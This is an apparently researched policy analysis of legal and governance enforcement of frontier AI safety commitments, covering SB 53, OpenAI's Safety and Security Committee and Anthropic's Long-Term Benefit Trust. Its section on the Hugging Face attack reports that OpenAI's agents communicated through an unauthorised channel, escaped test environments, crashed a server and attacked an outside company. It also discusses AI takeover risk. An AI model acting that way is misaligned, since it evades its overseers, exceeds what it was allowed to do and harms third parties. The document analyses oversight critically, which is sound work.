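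Two states have used such laws against OpenAI. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while putting commercial gain ahead of their safety. The state is seeking damages. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, according to Barmann's (2026) *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

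The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is in effect treating the company's descriptions of its safety practices as statements it can test in court. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. That claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

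Bonta is seeking civil penalties and an injunction, which could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. California's unfair-competition law caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation, but one misleading campaign can contain many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per misleading communication. In the small model, a fine had to exceed about $533 million to deter the insincere developer from promising. A fine that large would take about 213,000 violations at the $2,500 maximum, which is conceivable for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Prosecutors would still have to connect the violations to statements that reached consumers, and few consumers read safety frameworks.

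The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, can turn a company's voluntary promise into an order that the company can't change on its own. In 2012, Facebook accepted an FTC order to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. In the small model, a penalty that large would be more than enough to change the insincere developer's decision at the danger point. The FTC has reportedly begun investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

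Securities law protects investors in a similar way. People who bought or sold a company's shares can sue if it misled them about something important to the price. Usually, they must show that the company knew its statement was false or was severely reckless in making it, and that the statement caused their loss. They can win damages, while the Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines and injunctions. A company can protect itself by disclosing risks. Basu notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After such a warning, it would be hard for investors to claim they had not been told that AI was dangerous. It would be much harder for a company to defend a specific false claim, such as that outside experts had tested a model when they had not.

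Laws against deception can therefore make even the White House accord partly enforceable. If a signatory announces that an independent auditor has approved its controls, that claim has to be true. But these laws do little to stop a developer from changing its plans. It can publish a weaker policy and describe it accurately, or use language so vague that nobody can prove it false.

### California's SB 53

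California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) creates a more direct obligation by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

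*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. If policymakers impose detailed rules too early, they may entrench ineffective ones, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices. It requires them to disclose evidence about those practices and empowers government bodies to check what they disclose.

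The framework requirement applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish:

- a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally
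- a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and what outside evaluators did
- any significant change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious safety incident to the state, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

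*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that even the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law, SB 53. This is partly because the law generally counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes injury or death. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

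The penalty is tiny compared with what a delay could cost. Suppose a new AI model accounts for 1% of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation, or $14 billion, and investors require a return of 10% a year. Receiving that value a month late would cost about $117 million, even if OpenAI lost no customers to competitors. A $1 million fine equals the cost of about six hours of delay. In the small model, with a 50% chance of punishment, deterring the insincere developer from promising would take at least 534 violations at the maximum penalty. A court might count several violations in one release, but probably not hundreds.

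Even with a larger fine, SB 53 would let a developer weaken its framework, as long as it published and explained the change within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February 2026 rewrite without violating this rule. The law still makes it riskier for a developer to quietly ignore its framework, and the required explanation gives critics something to examine.

Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act relies on published frameworks and enforcement by the state attorney general. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators originally passed had penalties ten times as large and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois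 has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Two disputes over compliance

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high" under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

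OpenAI may have intended its interpretation from the start, but an outsider will struggle to prove a violation when a developer writes an ambiguous rule and later explains what it meant. The Midas Project has no standing to sue over the dispute under SB 53. The attorney general's public actions against OpenAI have concerned the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He served an investigative subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The caption of his November lawsuit cites the unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

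The Midas Project's second accusation depends less on interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

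OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance. If the attorney general proved one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If a court counted every missing tier separately, the twelve violations would raise the maximum to $12 million. Publishing the tiers would presumably have cost OpenAI far less than delaying a model, so the omission looks more like carelessness about the legal document than a calculated decision to pay the fine.

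### How an enforceable promise can shrink

When a law makes a developer's promises enforceable, the developer has a reason to promise less. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain called the new document "watered-down" and identified four differences. The last row of the table, based on Forlini's report, shows a difference that makes the new document stronger.

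| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with "critical" capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research | OpenAI will stop developing them further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
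| OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, capability thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibilities |
| Models used inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely limited to models released outside the company |
| Loss of control | No separate category | One of four risks for which OpenAI must assign a tier |

OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This explains why there are two documents, but not why the newer one omits particular commitments. One innocent explanation is that lawyers routinely leave out anything a law does not require, since each extra sentence gives an opponent something to sue over. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, alongside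 its voluntary policy.

California's fine is too small to explain much of this caution. Even if an extra commitment had a 10% chance of leading to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $100,000. The company may worry more about legal fees, having to hand over internal documents, or European fines, which can be much larger. If so, raising California's fine might make developers write even narrower frameworks, unless the law also specified which commitments the frameworks had to contain.

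The missing commitment on critical capabilities soon became relevant. In August 2026, less than three months after publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities. It paused some training and evaluation work until it could add stronger safeguards, but restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had still not updated the Preparedness Framework to specify the safeguards that a critical model needs. Whether the partial pause honoured OpenAI's promise to stop is debatable, but the attorney general would have trouble raising the question under SB 53, because the framework OpenAI wrote for that law contains no such promise.

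California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could make it less useful for developers to keep their voluntary safety policies separate from the documents they write for compliance. If the state can win by showing that OpenAI misled people about its internal safety policies, a voluntary policy may carry more legal risk than a compliance document. Developers would then have a stronger reason to follow their voluntary policies, but also a reason to make them vaguer.

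## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act earlier than a court, which usually hears about a dangerous model after the developer has released or mishandled it. The SSC is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. OpenAI cannot change this power as easily as it can change a safety framework, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the power a condition of the company's restructuring in October 2025.

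### From adviser to veto holder

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, initially as an advisory body that would make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo; and Nicole Seligman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, had left the company that month. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and suggested that Altman's role on the committee might attract scrutiny.

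Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined when OpenAI added him to its board. After a 90-day review, the board made the committee independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members, leaving out Altman and Taylor. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns, but it held this authority "along with the full board". OpenAI did not explain what would happen if the committee and the board disagreed.

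Three months later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with no such role. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would focus on charitable work in areas such as health and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares that proposal with the final outcome. Under pressure from the attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. In October the attorneys general announced they would not object to the restructuring, in return for 20 concessions.

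The concessions therefore reveal little about OpenAI's intentions. The company first proposed to do without them, then accepted them to complete a deal that removed the caps on its investors' profits. An insincere developer would probably have accepted them too. A veto can still stop a dangerous release even if agreeing to it did not signal a commitment to safety, as in the example where trust was worth $700 million.

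### What is public and what is not

The Attorney General of California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and directors may not weigh it against shareholders' financial interests or anything else. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its mission against shareholders' interests. The safety committee is bound by the same rule as OpenAI's board.

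The committee can require measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company therefore cannot avoid a halt by setting those thresholds too high. OpenAI's nonprofit must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar commitment to give "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance".

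The rules are spread over several documents, and some of the most important are not public.

| Document | What it contains | Public? | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's corporate charter | The mission-only rule for safety and security; the rules for appointing and removing the company's directors | Yes | The nonprofit must approve changes to the mission-only rule or to its own special rights |
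| The agreements with the attorneys general | The power to halt a release; the chair's access to information; a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board; an annual report | Yes | California's can end only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing |
| A resolution of the nonprofit's board, September 15, 2024 | The committee's authorities in full | No | Presumably by a new resolution, with advance notice to California if the change is material |
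| A contract between the nonprofit and the company | The committee's "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | No | Presumably by agreement between them; California must promptly receive any material amendment |
| A support and services agreement | Staff, technology and other resources that the company provides to the nonprofit free of charge | No | The company cannot end it without the nonprofit's written consent |

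The agreement with California describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. To tell which decisions require approval, an outsider would need to know that practice or read the contract.

If OpenAI broke the agreement, California's attorney general could take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fine. The deterrent is that a judge could order OpenAI to comply, which could cost the company the whole value of a blocked release.

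The agreement also allows the board to give up the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit holds that control through special shares, called Class N, and would lose several of its rights if it gave up the shares. That would probably count as a change of control, for which California must receive 21 days' notice. The attorney general could use the time to prepare a legal challenge, but the notice clause doesn't give him the right to block the change.

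### How a release reaches the committee

Before a major release, OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the results of their safety evaluations. OpenAI did not define "major" in its 2024 announcement. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on problems that appear after release. It meets representatives of the safety and security teams as well.

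As chair, Kolter can also attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about AI safety and security. This stops managers from telling the company's board about a danger while keeping it from him, though they could still keep it from both. The nonprofit can also ask for access to the company's research, models and employees, so the committee does not have to rely entirely on briefings.

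If the committee is not satisfied, it can ask for more data, require extra safeguards or halt the release. Its authority over work inside the company is less clear. The agreements put it in charge of overseeing "model development and deployment", but the only halt they expressly mention is to a release. The unpublished contract and resolution may determine whether it can stop a training run or an internal test.

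The company's managers and directors could not lawfully release a model that the committee had blocked. The nonprofit's full board is a greater threat to the committee's independence because it can presumably choose the members. The agreement with California made Kolter the chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee him a term. It requires notice of changes to the committee's authority but does not mention changes to its membership. A board that wanted a more compliant committee might therefore replace its members and leave its formal powers unchanged.

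Other shareholders have less power to remove directors. A two-thirds vote can remove directors from the company's board, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of them in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain estimated in 2026 that the nonprofit might own as little as 22.3% of the company. With that stake, if each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 86% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would then appoint the replacement. The removed director could also stay on the nonprofit's board, and therefore on the safety committee.

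### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk v. Altman, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the trial transcript. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he told the court. He said that on many other occasions the committee had delayed a model by asking for information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

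Outsiders know more about this veto than about most others over AI developers. Kolter's account, given under oath, shows that the committee had not approved every release without question. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because a company that expects difficult questions has a reason to prepare better evidence.

But in his published remarks, Kolter does not identify the models, the dangers or the length of the delays. The cost of a delay depends heavily on its length. In the earlier example, a new model accounted for $14 billion of OpenAI's value and investors required a return of 10% a year. Delaying that model by a week would cost about $27 million, while delaying it by six months would cost about $700 million. OpenAI might readily accept a delay of a week but fight one of six months.

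The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays they were willing to accept. Two formal requests are also a small sample. Even if OpenAI resisted half of all such requests, it would have a one-in-four chance of accepting the first two. In the small model, *v* is the chance that the committee stops a release it should stop. The testimony shows that *v* is above zero, but gives little idea of how high it would be if billions of dollars depended on the decision.

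### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested a different part of the arrangement, because no OpenAI release was pending. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI at first treated the attack primarily as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve difficult tasks.

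Not For Private Gain's chronology includes several points at which someone could have alerted the committee. OpenAI's AI agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May 12. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's technical report as an admission that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

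OpenAI's known statements about the committee concern its role after the attack. In July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". SecurityBrief Asia reported that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on its stricter controls and their effects. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decisions that led to the attack.

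If the committee heard nothing, its system of briefings failed, perhaps because staff did not understand the significance of what they had seen and so saw no reason to report it. A rule requiring staff to report every escape from a test environment would help, as would having someone inside the company who worked for the committee. If the committee did know by early July and let the tests resume, it needed members more willing to intervene, or clearer authority over internal tests, since better information would not have been enough.

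The committee's part in OpenAI's partial pause that August is also unknown. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training on models intended for release, was holding back its largest planned training run, and had suspended many other projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. The committee may have demanded these measures, approved them or only been told about them. Its part in the decision to restart the largest run is unknown too.

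A later dispute raised doubts about what safety staff will tell the committee. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported their claim that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the dismissals to the investigation. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a committee that relies on safety staff for candid accounts may not get them if those staff believe they could be fired for speaking up.

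### Part-time directors with two jobs

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough to use its veto. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board, and six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six was D'Angelo, a committee member in 2024, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, had joined both boards in July, and their banks are also customers. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but let the company's board decide whether outside interests compromise a director's judgment.

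The mission-only rule makes this overlap less serious than it looks. On a safety decision, a director owes the same duty to the mission on both boards and cannot justify a release by its profits. But a director who has spent months on the company's finances and launch plans may still find it hard to set them aside for one meeting.

The nonprofit also has money at stake. In the restructuring it received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years, equivalent to growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the committee's decisions about releases. The members would not receive the shares, but they could persuade themselves that a richer nonprofit serves the mission better.

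The committee may also have too few staff. Its members are part-time directors, overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of the nonprofit's staff worked on oversight. By September the nonprofit still had no chief executive. Yet the agreements oblige the company to supply whatever staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So if the committee lacks staff, it is probably because the nonprofit has not insisted on them.

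At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research. He replied that the company does AI research "and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the nonprofit does no research of its own, but it does not explain how a few part-time directors can check the company's research without help.

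Not For Private Gain's remaining complaint is that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as "safety and security". A narrow definition would reduce the committee's power without changing the agreements. The group asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which the company could classify as either a commercial or a safety matter. The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, has since described the committee's remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", but this broad description does not identify which decisions need approval. The committee's chair, Kolter, has not clarified this either. Syzov's Ukrainian report of September 11, 2026 noted that he had made no public comment on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views.

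### A second independent director

OpenAI has acted on one of the criticisms. The agreements gave it until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises the US government's AI testing centre. He also joined the safety committee, and he can observe the company's board but not vote on it. His appointment meets Delaware's requirement of two such directors. California's version refers to "one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. OpenAI could reasonably reply that Christiano gives the nonprofit the independent director that the term was evidently meant to secure.

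A company that wanted a quiet safety committee would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November he put the risk of an AI takeover closer to 10% and argued that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and did not report the board's views.

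His appointment should raise *v*, since he has the expertise to challenge a weak safety case and no position at the company to protect. But he may have only one vote in five, and if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve, members of the company's board form a majority of the committee. The pause he wants also concerns research rather than a release, and the committee's authority over research is uncertain. Christiano advised the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the committee has produced little that outsiders can verify.

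### The annual report and a share offering

Some of that evidence could come from the public report that the agreements require OpenAI to publish at least once a year, showing progress toward its mission. No report had appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. The group wanted the report to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what the committee had learned about the Hugging Face attack and when, and how many staff it had. The agreements do not require any of these details, so OpenAI could comply with a report that mostly describes its charitable grants.

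OpenAI is also preparing to go public, possibly in 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the July appointments to those plans. Nothing in the agreement with California ends the committee's power when the company's shares begin trading, and OpenAI would need the nonprofit's approval to create new shares with a vote in electing directors. Not For Private Gain nevertheless asked OpenAI to confirm that both the nonprofit's control and the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing.

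A stock market listing could weaken the committee's position even if its legal powers stayed the same. Every public delay would affect the share price, and directors would hear about it from investors. Selling new shares would also dilute the nonprofit's holding. If that holding fell from 22.3% to 15%, other shareholders could remove one of the company's directors with about 78% of their votes, instead of 86%. However, a prospectus must disclose important limits on the business. The committee's power to block the company's main product is such a limit, so OpenAI might have to describe the approval right it has kept private.

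## Anthropic's trust and its power to choose directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the company's directors, who oversee the managers deciding when to release a model. The trust's influence over a release depends on how those directors vote and on how fast the trustees can replace any who disagree with them. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

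Much of the public information about the trust comes from Anthropic's stock market debut. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. It completed the offering on November 20, having sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

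### The trustees and their directors

The trust has five seats for trustees. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four people who held them in October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
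- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined that month.

Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced earlier, was no longer a trustee.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Anthropic's managers therefore cannot dismiss a trustee on their own, although a trustee who loses the confidence of the others could lose their seat within a year. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, so a delayed release does not reduce their wealth. An outsider would also want to know how much the trustees are paid, since pay is another financial tie.

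The trust also has an unusual legal form. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a Delaware purpose trust, whose trustees manage it for a purpose rather than for particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their interests, but the public has no comparable right here, even though the trust's purpose concerns all of humanity.

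When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, the trust could choose one of the company's five directors and was due to choose three later. It can now choose four of seven. In early October the directors it had chosen were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

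### Who votes on what

Anthropic's five classes of stock separate voting rights from rights to profits. Its Class N stock is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all the shares | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
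| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most shareholder questions. The founders' share carries 50.1% of that vote no matter how much stock is issued, so Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders would usually have no influence on the result. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the share, it follows the Class A holders' vote. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company.

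The trust's share does not expire, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in elections for the trust's four seats. But Zinner notes that filling one of those seats requires additional approval. If the founders or the rest of the board could withhold that approval, the trust could freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

This structure gives public investors and business partners little say over the board. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, and the shares that suppliers bought alongside the public offering are all non-voting. Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent, but Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, so even a director whom no investor can remove has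 a financial reason to worry about a long delay.

### From a trustee's concern to a delay

The trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which cites the registration statement. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not tell from the prospectus who would have the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

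A board can normally overrule a chief executive, whether or not a policy includes this power. The trustees would therefore have to act through the board to stop a release against the managers' wishes. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the danger | A director or employee alerts a trustee, or the trustees read about it in a Risk Report | Days if somebody speaks up; up to six months if the trustees wait for the next report |
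| Agree to act | If the trustees decide by majority, three of the present four must agree | Days to weeks |
| Persuade the board | The trust's directors propose a delay and win a vote | Days for an emergency meeting; weeks for a regular one |
| Replace directors | If its directors refuse, the trust removes some of them and elects others | Days if candidates are ready; months if not |
| Enforce the decision | The board instructs the chief executive, and replaces him if he refuses | Days to weeks |

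If someone warns the trustees early and the directors are sympathetic, the process might take a week or two. If the trustees have to search for new directors, it could take half a year. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty more than four months later. Anthropic could easily release a model in less time than that. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, so a new board could still withdraw a model after release, but it could not undo any harm the model had already caused.

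The trust has some direct powers, though their extent is unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important company decisions. One known example is that Risk Reports relying largely on competitors' behaviour need its approval. The charter in force before the offering also required the trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock. For some other actions, that charter gave the trust only advance notice. The examples loops gives are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Offering customers a model through Anthropic's own service would not obviously count as a transfer.

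Each step that could fail lowers *v*, the chance that a veto works. Suppose the trustees have a 60% chance of learning about a danger in time, a 50% chance of then agreeing to act, and a 50% chance of getting a majority of directors to order a delay before the release. Multiplying these gives *v* = 0.15, just above the 0.13 or so needed to deter the insincere developer in the original example. If the chance of getting a majority falls to 40% because the trustees have no replacement directors ready, *v* is 0.12, which is too low.

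### A disagreement over a release

Suppose that ambiguous test results suggest a new model could help someone design a dangerous virus. A competitor is about to release a similar model. The founders want to release theirs, and three of the four trustees want to wait for better safeguards.

The board meets with all seven seats filled. The three directors elected by the general vote side with the founders. Two of the trust's four directors also find the managers' case convincing, so the board supports the release by five votes to two. The trustees then replace those two directors with people who favour waiting. When the board votes again, it orders a delay by four to three.

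The founders cannot use their 50.1% to reverse this, because it doesn't apply to the trust's seats. They could try to amend the charter, but Delaware law requires the board to approve an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's directors now hold a majority of its seats. The founders would still have practical leverage, such as threatening to resign and take employees with them.

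If one of the two replacements needs approval and does not get it, the new board instead has six members, who split three to three. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei could break the tie in favour of the release.

A vacancy can therefore transfer power to the chief executive without anyone changing the charter. After Narasimhan's appointment in April, the trust had chosen a majority of the sitting directors, but it lost that majority within weeks, when Kreps resigned. From then until at least early October, Amodei could have broken a tie between the trust's three directors and the other three.

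### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the registration statement, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expected the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them had left.

The cover of the registration statement does not support this claim for ordinary decisions. The founders' share carries votes on "matters submitted to stockholders generally", including the election of directors other than those the trust chooses, while employees' special shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters". A disputed release would normally go to the board, so neither group could use a general shareholder vote to reverse a delay.

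The claim is more plausible for changes to the trust itself. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employee shares would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If the tie is between the founders and the trust, the employees can decide against either one. Popular AI describes the employee votes as covering "specified protections". If changing one of those protections requires the employees' consent as well as everyone else's, the employee shares make the trust harder to weaken. Which description is right depends on the list of limited matters and how the votes combine.

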